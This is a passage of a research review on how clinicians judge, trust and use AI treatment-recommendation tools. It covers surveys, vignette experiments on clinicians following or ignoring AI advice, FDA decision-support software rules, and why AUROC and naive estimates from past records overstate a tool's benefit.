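High ratings on questions like these mean little by themselves, because a physician can call everything important. In the 2026 survey, most respondents called 19 of the 21 features important. In *Future Medical Artificial Intelligence Application Requirements and Expectations of Physicians*, a survey of German university hospitals, 276 of 303 physicians (91%) agreed that AI systems should be scientifically evaluated before they are introduced, a statement few doctors seem likely to reject.

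The order of the ratings is more informative. Physicians rated proof and validation well above recommendations from leaders and colleagues, but one primary care clinician in the antidepressant study would have been comfortable with a medical society's backing and good reports from colleagues. The two findings may be compatible. Doctors probably like to think that evidence persuades them, and they answer questionnaires outside the 20-minute appointments in which they have no time to read it.

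### Whom clinicians want to do the checking

The AMA did not say who the "trusted entity" in its question might be. Rao, Nwokemodo-Ihejirika and colleagues asked about this more directly in *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care and Preferences* (2026), a survey about the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In early 2025 they invited 22,918 people on the mailing list of a hospital group's innovation centre, and 335 (1.5%) responded, about two-thirds of them senior physicians.

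Respondents could choose as many regulators as they liked, and 65% chose professional medical associations, 60% hospitals and other health care organisations, 52% government agencies and 29% technology companies. Two-thirds had no confidence in existing oversight. These percentages may not hold for clinicians in general, because people who join such a list are likely to be keener on new technology than their colleagues, and 78% of the respondents worked in the north-eastern United States.

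Rao and colleagues asked who should regulate these models, but not what evidence the regulator should demand. A doctor who wants a medical society to vet a tool leaves that society to decide whether accuracy on past records is good enough.

The AMA's respondents also wanted government oversight. In 2024, 47% of them ranked more oversight by bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, first among five regulatory actions. In 2026 the AMA added two options, clear rules on legal liability and monitoring of products already on sale, and both ranked above FDA oversight on average. FDA oversight could have ranked lower because of the added options, even if no one had changed their mind. Clinicians worried about liability also have a reason to want an official endorsement, even one that gives them no information about patients, because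 it might help to defend them if the tool's advice turns out badly.

### Choice experiments

In a choice experiment, researchers show people pairs of imaginary products that differ in several features and ask which they would choose. From many such choices, they can estimate how much each feature matters to respondents. This avoids the problem with ratings, because a respondent who wants the more accurate tool may have to accept a slower or more expensive one.

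Zhang, Liu and colleagues reviewed 27 such studies of health AI in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (2026), seven of them with health professionals. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 settings studied, but for decision-support tools, ease-of-use features came first in four of seven settings. Effectiveness came first in the only experiment with professionals that the review classified as treatment, which had 82 participants in Australian radiation oncology.

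None of the review's categories of features covers the kind of evidence behind a tool. In *Physicians' preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, for example, von Wedel and Hagist (2022) asked 114 German radiologists to choose between hypothetical tools that differed in provider, application, effect on quality, time saved and price. Because the tools were hypothetical, the radiologists had no reason to doubt the stated effect on quality, whereas a clinician choosing a real tool has to work out whether the developer's figure is true. The experiment therefore measures how much doctors value quality, but not what would convince them that a tool improves it.

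The closest anyone has come to measuring how people trade accuracy against endorsement is an experiment with the US public. About 3,000 adults each compared six pairs of imaginary visits in which AI helped to diagnose a rash (EndoAI, 2026). The visits differed in how well the AI performed relative to physicians, whether a clinician was present, what people were told about the training data, and whether the FDA, the Mayo Clinic or the local hospital had approved or certified the AI. Performance had the largest influence. FDA approval and the certifications also made people more likely to trust and choose the AI, according to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*. Repeating the experiment with physicians making a treatment decision, and including a published outcome trial among the features, would show how much accuracy clinicians will give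 up for trial evidence.

### When the survey describes a treatment decision

Kim, Ryan and colleagues studied decisions closer to those that treatment-recommendation tools address. For *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (2026), they drew a random sample of 10,000 US family and internal medicine physicians and closed the survey when 420 (about 4%) had completed it. Each physician read about a fictional patient and a fictional tool called MedAssist. The survey randomly varied whether the patient might need an antidepressant or a referral for an attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) assessment, and whether the tool recommended going ahead.

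The researchers also randomly assigned the physicians to read a short or long description of MedAssist. The short one had five sentences about how the hospital used the tool and which patient records it drew on. The long one had ten sentences and also covered where the tool was developed, its training data, and its AUROC. The longer description made no significant difference to how effective the physicians thought the tool was or how confident they felt. Physicians who read it rated their confidence in the decision itself 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

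The extra sentences gave the kind of evidence that developers usually publish, and they barely changed physicians' views. They didn't cover whether patients did better, so the experiment can't show whether a trial result would have changed those views. In *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, a survey about diagnosis rather than treatment, 43% of clinicians were interested in AI support and 33% were not, and the information they received about the AI again made no significant difference.

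The physicians who read about prescribing trusted MedAssist slightly less than those who read about a referral, rating it 0.21 points lower on whether it would give consistent recommendations. They also expected to rely more on their own examination. This result was exploratory, but it fits with interviews in which clinicians asked more of treatment tools.

Previous experience with AI had a clearer effect. Physicians who had used AI or knew it well agreed more strongly, by 0.35 points, that MedAssist had improved the care they provided. The tool and the patient were both fictional, so the tool itself could not have justified the difference.

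Doctors' survey answers may not match what they do. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs, in some cases with an AI suggestion and a simple explanation of it. How useful doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations influenced their prescriptions.

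### What the FDA checks, and what it leaves alone

Busy clinicians often rely on endorsements instead of reading studies, and official approval is the most obvious endorsement. In the 2024 AMA survey, 69% of physicians said a tool's regulatory status would help them understand what it could do.

The FDA grants "clearance" to most of the medical software it regulates. To get it, a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but usually doesn't have to show that patients do better when clinicians use it. Clearance means the FDA accepted the comparison for a stated use, so a clinician who wants outcome evidence has to look for it separately. According to DHInsights, the agency has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, most of them for radiology and other imaging.

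Many treatment-recommendation tools may never go through this process. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on which software that covers. The law firms Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describe the conditions. The software must:

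- not analyse medical images or signals, such as those from a monitoring device;
- work by displaying or analysing medical information;
- support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A tool that ranks antidepressants from age, symptom scores and past prescriptions, and shows its reasons, could plausibly meet all four conditions. The FDA would then not have assessed it, so neither its lack of clearance nor a sales brochure stating that it "complies with FDA rules" would be evidence of how well it works. The sepsis model would have more difficulty meeting the conditions, since it works from vital signs and a clinician can't easily see why it recommends one dose over another.

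Under the last condition, the clinician's review replaces the regulator's as the safeguard. That works when the recommendation is based on a guideline the clinician knows or a dose calculation they can repeat, but much less well for a machine-learned treatment choice, which a clinician can check only against the outcomes of other patients.

The FDA has recently loosened its approach to software that gives only one recommendation, which it used to treat more strictly than software that offered several. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will no longer enforce its device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter point out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", so in practice developers will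 make the first judgement. The day after it issued the new guidance, the FDA also withdrew its separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. Later that month, respondents to the AMA's survey ranked FDA oversight third among seven ways to increase their trust.

### Guidelines and journals

When a medical society includes a tool in its guideline, a panel of specialists has reviewed the evidence and decided that it supports some use of the tool. This is closer to what clinicians ask for, since panels usually consider patient outcomes, and 68% of physicians in the 2024 AMA survey said an evaluation by their specialty society would be useful. But a guideline's advice can rest on weak evidence, as the sepsis panel's advice on early fluids does, and the same could be true of its advice on a tool, so clinicians need to see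 the evidence grade as well as the society's name.

Medical societies also endorse principles, and these endorsements are easy to mistake for endorsements of products. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (2026) that delegates to the AMA's 2026 annual meeting moved to have evidence-based care built into all health AI. The same article quotes an op-ed by the AMA's chief, Dr Whyte, written in response to a Utah pilot in which AI prescribes without a doctor. He wrote that physicians must trust that these systems "have been rigorously evaluated" before they enter patient care. As with "validated", it is unclear from this phrase whether the evaluation should measure accuracy or patients' health.

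Publication in a leading journal means that editors found a study important and reviewers found no fatal flaw in it, but the study need not be a trial. Komorowski and colleagues, for example, published the AI Clinician in *Nature Medicine* using evidence from past patients' records. The intensive-care clinician who mentioned the *New England Journal of Medicine* wanted a study there that showed better outcomes, so the journal's name alone would not have been enough.

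### An endorsement based on old trials

Without running a new trial, developers can give a guideline panel or a regulator stronger evidence than past records provide by re-analysing a completed trial with the check that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe.

Suppose a trial randomly assigned 600 patients with depression to sertraline or mirtazapine. Years later, developers run their tool on the data collected before treatment. It recommends sertraline for 300 patients and mirtazapine for the other 300. In each group, 50% of the patients who got the recommended drug recovered, compared with 40% of those who got the other one. If everyone had received the same drug, 45% would have recovered, compared with 50% if everyone had received the drug the tool recommended.

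This is good evidence that the tool can tell which drug suits which patient, because the drugs were assigned at random. But it holds only if the developers didn't use the trial to build the tool. Ostinelli and colleagues used 130 trials to build PETRUSHKA, so those trials can't also be used to test it.

A clinician would still not see the five-point gain, because clinicians don't give everybody the same drug. They ask about sleep, weight and earlier treatment. If they already pick the better drug for 70% of these patients, 47% recover without the tool, and perfect use of it adds three points. If they accept its advice only half the time when it contradicts them, it adds 1.5 points. A panel could endorse the tool on the five-point figure without misreading the trial, but in that last case a general practitioner who took the figure as a forecast for their own patients would expect more than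 three times the real benefit.

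## Experiments on how clinicians use recommendations and evidence about them

How much a tool helps patients depends on which of its recommendations clinicians accept. Experiments record the choices clinicians make, whereas interviews and surveys record what they expect to do. Most experiments use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of real or invented patients. These let researchers deliberately give wrong advice, or choose when to reveal evidence about a tool, without harming anyone.

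### When a model contradicts a trial

Clinicians who want proof that a treatment works usually ask for a randomised trial. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) examined what physicians do when a model's output conflicts with a trial's results. Of 284 physicians invited at two academic institutions, 32 took part: 16 residents in internal medicine, 13 fellows in blood diseases and cancer, and three senior doctors. None was over 40.

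Each physician treated 12 versions of the same imaginary patient, a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The versions differed in his general fitness, kidney disease, lung disease and genetic risk. The physician chose between two unnamed treatments, "red" and "blue", and chose again each time more evidence appeared:

1. results of a simulated trial, in which red always held the cancer back for longer and side effects were similar;
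2. a simulated model's forecast for this particular patient on each treatment;
3. figures for the model's performance on outside data, and a statement of whether its training data included similar patients.

The physicians saw patients in random order but all received the evidence in the same order. The study therefore compares each physician's earlier and later choices and has no separate control group.

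In one version, the man would have qualified for the trial, but the model predicted no benefit from the red treatment, and 21 of the 32 physicians (66%) switched to blue. In another, the model also predicted more side effects with red, and 28 (88%) switched. Most of the physicians who followed the model did so based on its prediction alone, before seeing any information about its validation.

Switching could have been the right choice, because a trial gives an average and a good model might capture something about a man with high-risk genetics that the average hides. But the physicians had no reason to think that the model was good. One said in an interview afterwards that they felt very confident if they accepted the forecast and assumed "it's a perfect model". Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that the screen may also have encouraged switching by labelling the trial "Population Level"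 and the forecast "Patient Level". The physicians also had to pick red or blue, and could not wait or ask a colleague.

The third step did affect physicians' confidence, which rose when they learned that the model had trained on patients like theirs and fell when they learned that it had not. Their treatment choices changed less. In one version, neither the trial nor the training data covered patients like this man, and 23 physicians switched to blue after seeing the model's forecast. Only three changed treatment again when told that the model had not trained on similar patients. One interviewee had taken the warning as "a disclaimer and not a big deal", and another trusted the tool more "because it's being honest about it". In a similar version where the model forecast more side effects with blue, nine changed treatment after the warning. Perhaps they were more willing to act on it because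 they already had a reason to prefer red.

For three of the patients, the physicians also learned the result of a replication check, which tested whether the model gave the same answer as the trial when applied to past records of patients matched to those in the trial. Their confidence tended to rise when the check succeeded and fall when it failed, although the change was statistically significant for only one patient. Yet when asked to describe the check in their own words, 20 of the 32 physicians were unsure or got it wrong.

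### Wrong advice about antidepressants

Jacobs, who led the interviews about an antidepressant tool in primary care, also ran an experiment on how clinicians choose antidepressants, reported in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021). The researchers recruited 220 US clinicians online, 195 of them in psychiatry. Each made 17 antidepressant choices for fictional patients, in random order. Five choices came with no advice, and the other 12 came with a simulated recommendation that was right two-thirds of the time.

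Five specialists in psychiatric drugs set the standard for a correct choice by rating 24 antidepressants for each patient as best (1 point), fair (0.5) or poor (0). Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with correct recommendations and 0.299 with incorrect ones. Only the drop with incorrect recommendations was statistically significant. Overall, clinicians averaged 0.356 with the tool, almost the same as without it, but they would have averaged 0.667 if they had accepted every recommendation.

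Taken at face value, these scores imply a break-even point. Correct advice added 0.027 and wrong advice took away 0.058, so a tool has to be right about 68% of the time before it helps at all:

0.058 ÷ (0.027 + 0.058) ≈ 0.68

The figure is rough because the true gain from correct advice may be zero, in which case only a perfectly accurate tool would avoid harm. But it shows why a tool can choose treatments much better than clinicians do and still fail to improve their choices.

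Explanations did not help clinicians spot the errors. Jacobs and colleagues randomly varied what accompanied each recommendation: nothing, a meaningless sentence, a list of the four items in the patient's history that most influenced it, or prescribing rules. None made a difference when the advice was right. When it was wrong, clinicians scored lowest, at 0.262, when shown the list of items. The primary care clinicians in the interviews had found a similar display unhelpful.

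The clinicians' own reports did not reflect how the recommendations affected their decisions. They rated their confidence at about 3.6 or 3.7 on a five-point scale whether they had good advice, bad advice or none. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all, yet clinicians more familiar with it rated the recommendations as more useful. The intensive-care doctors in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* were no better at judging what had influenced them.

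The experiment provides limited evidence about validation because the researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, to stop the clinicians from forming a view of the tool's accuracy. The clinicians were therefore responding to advice with no track record, the kind clinicians say they would not rely on.

### When the patients' results contradict the advice

A clinician who has used a tool for months could, in theory, validate it from experience. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors do this in two online experiments, with 105 and 118 participants who said they were practising doctors. Each saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then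 immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

The labels were unrelated to recovery in both experiments. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the doctors rated how effective the drug had been for each group, from 0 to 100. The correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

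| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 70 | 51 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 68 | 47 |

At least in the second experiment, the doctors had access to the evidence. On average they left 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and saw about 13 of those 19 recover anyway, but they still concluded that the drug worked.

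In the first experiment, the doctors' decisions also made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. An analyst who checked the labels against these recoveries would conclude that the AI had been right, unless they compared only the treated patients in each group.

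Vinas and colleagues randomised the order of the patients but had no comparison group with human labels or no labels, so the experiments can't show that doctors defer to AI in particular. The team had found the same pattern among members of the public in 2025. They concede that the doctors may have behaved reasonably. Nobody had told the doctors whether the system was experimental, so they probably assumed that someone had already validated it, and medicine trains doctors to follow established protocols without retesting each one on their own patients. That explains why they gave the drug to one group more than the other, but it is a weaker defence of their ratings, which they made after seeing 60 results.

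The doctors' opinions of the AI again predicted their behaviour poorly. In the first experiment, they rated its reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but those who rated it higher did not follow its labels significantly more closely.

### Doctors who hold back

Other experiments found the opposite problem. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, surveyed 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of all Danish clinics. For each of six fictional patients with a possible urinary tract infection, the physicians estimated the chance of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a test result, positive or negative at random, and answered both questions again. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the result came from an AI tool, and the rest that it came from a dipstick, the strip test that Danish doctors use routinely.

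The researchers gave the dipstick and the AI tool the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (60%), so the same result from either should have changed physicians' estimates equally. For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result should raise the estimate to 67% and a negative one should lower it to 25%. The physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, but by 41% less after the same result from the AI. Of those given the AI result, 34% barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those given the dipstick result. The physicians responded less to the AI even though the researchers had asked them to assume that it was clinically approved.

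Doubting the AI led physicians to give too little weight to its negative results, which are the more informative ones. They were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. When asked what they had considered, physicians who used the tool tended to mention its accuracy or the extra data behind it, while those who ignored it tended to mention scepticism or a lack of transparency. None mentioned legal liability.

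Huang and colleagues then showed the physicians both results at once for three more patients. They told half of the physicians that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added nothing. These physicians changed their estimates almost exactly as much as those who believed that the two results were independent. Similarly, a clinician who checks a treatment-recommendation tool's advice against the patient's blood pressure may feel reassured when the two agree, even though the tool had already used that blood pressure reading.

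*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. The Danish study compared AI with a urine test rather than a specialist's opinion. The label may have mattered less here because a written consultation, unlike a bare "positive", gives a doctor something to judge. The similar adoption rates do not show that the doctors could tell good advice from bad.

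Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 such studies, which had similarly mixed findings. Experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than inexperienced ones, though not in every study. Explanations can raise trust, including in wrong recommendations. Clinicians' existing attitudes to AI also influenced whether they accepted its advice, an effect Vinas and colleagues did not find.

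### Turning poor advice into better decisions

The most encouraging result comes from *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment that followed a think-aloud study Sivaraman led in 2023. It tested a different model on 228 US critical care physicians, using six vignettes based on the records of real patients with complicated illness. Five specialists had already rated every possible treatment for each patient, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the panel's top rating.

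The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see the model's advice in one of three forms: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice.

| | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
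| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation was poor advice in these cases, but the physicians who saw it did far better than the advice. They also did significantly better than physicians who were shown options to avoid. They did better than physicians with no advice too, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077), so the experiment does not establish that the tool helped.

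The share of physicians who picked exactly the recommended treatment rose from 8% without advice to 27% with it, and the rise did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. But many who saw poor advice chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the recommended fluids with a different vasopressor plan, and those choices were often optimal. The researchers had seen this negotiation in 2023, and this time they also measured whether it worked. That result comes from a secondary analysis, though, and the treatments next to a poor recommendation may have been good by chance.

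A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder. One said it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". That fits a randomised trial described in *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), in which physicians with access to a chatbot did better on patient-care tasks and spent longer on each case. If the benefit comes from a second look, part of it might come from any prompt to reconsider, regardless of the model's quality.

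### Showing people how good a tool is

Doctors in the survey about the fictional MedAssist tool barely changed their views after reading about its AUROC. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of presenting a tool's performance. The participants were 272 US adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. They needed no medical knowledge, because the task was to guess from a few facts whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Each made 40 guesses for a cash bonus and learned after each one whether it was right. Four groups had help from an AI that was correct 80% of the time.

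| What participants saw | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after being told that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI, by about two more correct guesses out of 40. Stating the AI's overall accuracy made people follow it more often, which is useful only if they follow it in the right cases. A figure for the individual case could help them recognize when not to follow it.

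Seeing the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases could also mislead participants. The researchers chose the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a reassuringly high figure. Participants who saw either figure were more likely to go along with those errors than participants who saw only the prediction, and less likely to go along with errors that came with a low figure.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026), which shares four authors with the earlier study, uses these results to recommend how decision-support tools should inform physicians. It describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is "wrong but confident". The original data only weakly support this claim. People who saw similar-case accuracy followed confident errors slightly less often than people who saw confidence scores, but the difference was not significant, and the confidence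 group had the higher average score. The experiment is also weak evidence about physicians, who have professional knowledge that the AI lacks and seldom learn within seconds whether they were right.

Still, the basic idea matches the Dutch clinicians' wish to know whether the training data covered patients like theirs. The myeloma physicians' confidence also rose and fell in line with that information. The Danish physicians changed their estimates more after a positive AI result when the stated sensitivity and specificity were higher.

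The wording of accuracy information also affects how many errors people make when using an AI. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people classified samples of dark and light cells with help from an AI that was wrong on one type of sample. People who read that the AI was "20% wrong" made errors on 13% of those samples, compared with 20% for people who read that it was "80% correct" and 29% for people who read neither. The two statements give the same accuracy, but developers have a reason to prefer "80% correct" because it sounds more favorable.

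The effect of performance figures on clinicians is harder to isolate. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports on clinicians who assessed sore throats remotely. They recommended a confirmatory test for 45% of negative cases when the AI's prediction came with its performance figures, and for 30% when they used the Centor score, a simple symptom checklist. Both the tool and the information about it differed, so the extra caution can't be attributed to the figures alone. Among the groups that used the AI, the type of information made no significant difference. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on trauma care, researchers withheld the performance figure to avoid biasing clinicians. They told them that a simulated system could make mistakes, but not that it was right 75% of the time.

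### Why clinicians' answers and choices differ

A wrong choice in a vignette harms nobody, so clinicians may accept a suggestion that they would check when treating a real patient. Vignettes also leave out the examination and the conversation with the patient, so the advice makes up a larger share of the information the clinician has. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that current evaluations of this kind often fail to capture when AI is and isn't useful to clinicians.

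The experiments only partly support the explanation that clinicians followed the AI because the stakes were low. A third of the Danish physicians ignored it, and AI also influenced physicians in a more realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians prescribed fluids and vasopressors in a physical simulation of an intensive care unit, and they changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion. No real patient was at risk, however, and only research in live care can show how much that matters.

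Deciding whether to adopt a tool also differs from deciding whether to use it on one case. The interviewed clinicians were thinking about adoption when they asked for trials. In the experiments, someone else had already put the tool on the screen, and a doctor could reasonably take its presence as a sign that it had passed some test. The physician who assumed "a perfect model" reasoned this way, and Vinas and colleagues suspect that their participants did too. The Danish results show the limits of that explanation, because an explicit assurance of approval did not persuade the sceptics. No experiment has yet randomly assigned clinicians to either choose a tool or receive one, which would test the idea directly.

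A recommendation can also anchor judgement, meaning that people start from the suggested answer and adjust too little. The antidepressant and sepsis experiments fit this well, since clinicians moved towards bad advice at least about as readily as towards good advice. The myeloma study fits less well. Its physicians saw the trial first, so anchoring should have kept them on red, but most left it as soon as the forecast disagreed. Anchoring could explain why so few went back after the warning about the training data.

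Clinicians may therefore be sincere both in what they say and in what they choose. Those who say they need a trial before trusting a tool are describing how they would decide whether to adopt it. Once they are using it, the evidence suggests that its advice changes what many of them choose, and that a note about its quality affects how they feel about the choice more than the choice itself.

### Evidence before adoption

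Clinicians do not reliably reject bad advice, so a hospital cannot introduce an unproven tool and count on its staff to filter the output. In the antidepressant study, clinicians chose worse drugs when the advice was wrong but felt no less confident. The doctors in Vinas's study failed to recognize a useless drug after 60 patients with immediate results, and a general practitioner who prescribes an antidepressant waits weeks for a single result. The sepsis physicians made better decisions than the poor recommendations they received, but did only about as well as they would have without the tool. Evidence is therefore most useful before a tool is installed, when it can still prevent a bad one from being adopted.

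Hussain and colleagues agree that individual clinicians should not have to appraise each model. They would instead have regulators screen tools in advance, tools warn clinicians about unfamiliar kinds of patient, and medical schools teach AI. But they doubt that trials can be the main answer, because trials are slow and expensive and developers will produce models faster than anyone can test them. That objection is stronger for tools that developers update often than for a tool that ranks the same few antidepressants for years.

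Seeing evidence beforehand might also help with the opposite error, ignoring a tool that deserves trust. The Danish physicians were given the AI's sensitivity and specificity and an assurance of approval, and many still gave it too little weight. Like the myeloma physicians and the antidepressant prescribers, they had no trial showing that patients did better when doctors used the tool. Researchers have yet to test whether the evidence clinicians ask for most often would change what they do.

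## Accuracy on past records, the usual validation in machine-learning papers

Clinicians who look for evidence about a tool will mostly find tests on patients whose treatment is already over. In *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, Bedi, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 519 studies of large language models. Accuracy was the main measure in 95.4% of them. Only 5% used data from real patient care, and only one study (0.2%) dealt with writing prescriptions. A later review in *Nature Medicine*, summarised in Hawaii Medical Journal (2026), covered 4,609 studies of such models in clinical medicine up to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (22.7%) used real patient data and 19 were prospective randomised trials. According to Ferreira and Rosa (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare*, researchers also do not yet apply standard evaluation methods consistently.

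The sepsis and antidepressant tools described so far use other kinds of model, for which the counts are older and smaller. Tulk Jesso, Kelliher and colleagues (2022), in *Inclusion of Clinicians in the Development and Evaluation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, found 24 studies in which designers had built a working tool and asked clinicians about it. Fifteen claimed some validation of the tool, four gave its accuracy without comparing it with clinical experts, and five reported neither. The reviewers call clinicians' expertise the "gold standard" for such tests. That standard makes sense for reading an X-ray, but a treatment tool could meet it by recommending what clinicians already do.

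Papers on treatment-recommendation tools rely on three measures: AUROC, concordance, and off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate how patients would have done if clinicians had followed the tool's recommendations. A tool can score well on all three even if using it would not help any patients.

### AUROC and the choice between two drugs

Suppose 200 patients have depression, half of them mild and half severe. Whichever drug they get, 60% of the mild group and 20% of the severe group reach remission, meaning their symptoms fall below a set cut-off. A model predicts remission from severity alone.

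AUROC compares every patient who remitted with every patient who did not. Here 80 patients remitted (60 mild, 20 severe) and 120 did not (40 mild, 80 severe), which makes 9,600 pairs. The model ranks a pair correctly when the patient who remitted was mild and the other severe, which happens in 60 × 80 = 4,800 pairs. In another 4,000 pairs both patients were equally ill, so the model gives them the same score, and each of these ties counts as half:

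AUROC = (4,800 + ½ × 4,000) ÷ 9,600 ≈ 0.71

A result of 0.71 would be good for depression, but the model can't help clinicians choose a drug because its forecast is the same for every drug.

In the invented trial of sertraline and mirtazapine, 50% of patients recovered on the drug the tool recommended and 40% on the other one. If the tool can predict only those two recovery rates, and half the patients happened to get the recommended drug, its AUROC is about 0.55, barely better than guessing. Yet giving everyone the recommended drug would raise recovery from 45% to 50%. A developer who chose the model with the higher AUROC would reject this tool and keep the useless one.

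The two numbers diverge because any information that separates patients who do well from patients who do badly can raise a model's AUROC. How ill patients are at the start probably separates them better than which of two effective drugs they take. So AUROC doesn't measure how much better a particular patient would do on one drug than on another, which is what the clinician wants to know.

### An antidepressant model with an AUROC of 0.65

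The company Aifred Health built its antidepressant tool around a model that predicts remission on each of ten treatments (eight single drugs and two combinations). Benrimoh, Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model for Differential Treatment Benefit Prediction*, describe how they made and tested the model. Six of the eleven authors were employees or shareholders of the company.

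The team started with 57 studies of antidepressants and kept 22, which covered 9,042 adults with at least moderate depression. They preferred trials to ordinary medical records because doctors in a trial do not choose the drug. The model uses 25 facts about the patient, such as age, insomnia, guilt and suicidal thoughts. The team trained it on about 80% of the patients, tuned it on another 10%, and held back the remaining 875 for a final test.

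The AUROC on those 875 patients was 0.65, which just met the target the team had set beforehand. The model's yes-or-no forecasts of remission were right for 60% of the patients. Since 43.4% of them remitted, predicting "no remission" for everyone would have been right for 56.6%, so the model got about 30 more patients right. Benrimoh and colleagues say this is in line with other models on such data, and depression is hard to forecast. But as the 0.71 example shows, neither figure shows whether the model picks drugs well.

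The team therefore also estimated, in two ways, how many more patients would go into remission if everyone took the drug the model ranked highest.

The first, labelled "naive" in the paper, uses the model's own forecasts. It takes the highest of the ten predicted chances of remission for each test patient. These average 54.0%, about ten points above the 43.6% given as the baseline. But the highest of ten uncertain forecasts tends to be too high. Suppose all ten treatments worked equally well for everybody and the forecasts missed the truth by about five points at random (a standard deviation of five). The highest of the ten would average nearly eight points too high, so a worthless model would appear to offer a large gain.

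The paper's own numbers contain a sign of this, or of something similar. On average, the model rated a patient's best drug 10.8 points above the worst one. That puts its forecast for the worst drug at about 43%, which is the rate patients actually achieved on whichever drug their trial had given them. Either almost all of them had received one of the least suitable drugs or, as seems more likely, the forecasts were somewhat too high.

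The second analysis, which the team calls "conservative", uses real outcomes. Among patients who happened to receive the drug the model recommended, 55.1% remitted, compared with 43.2% overall. This is the better test, and it is similar to the re-analysis of old trials that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. The paper presents this as a result on the test data, but according to the methods section and the notes to the results, the team ran the analysis on the 8,167 patients used for training and tuning. The model had already adapted to those patients, so it will tend to perform better on them than on new ones.

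Pooling the trials can also bias comparisons between drugs. Chance decides who gets which drug within a single trial, but across the 22 trials, run between 1991 and 2016, the drug also depends on which trial a patient joined, and some trials gave everyone the same drug. If the trials that used escitalopram recruited patients who were more likely to improve anyway, escitalopram would look more effective than it is.

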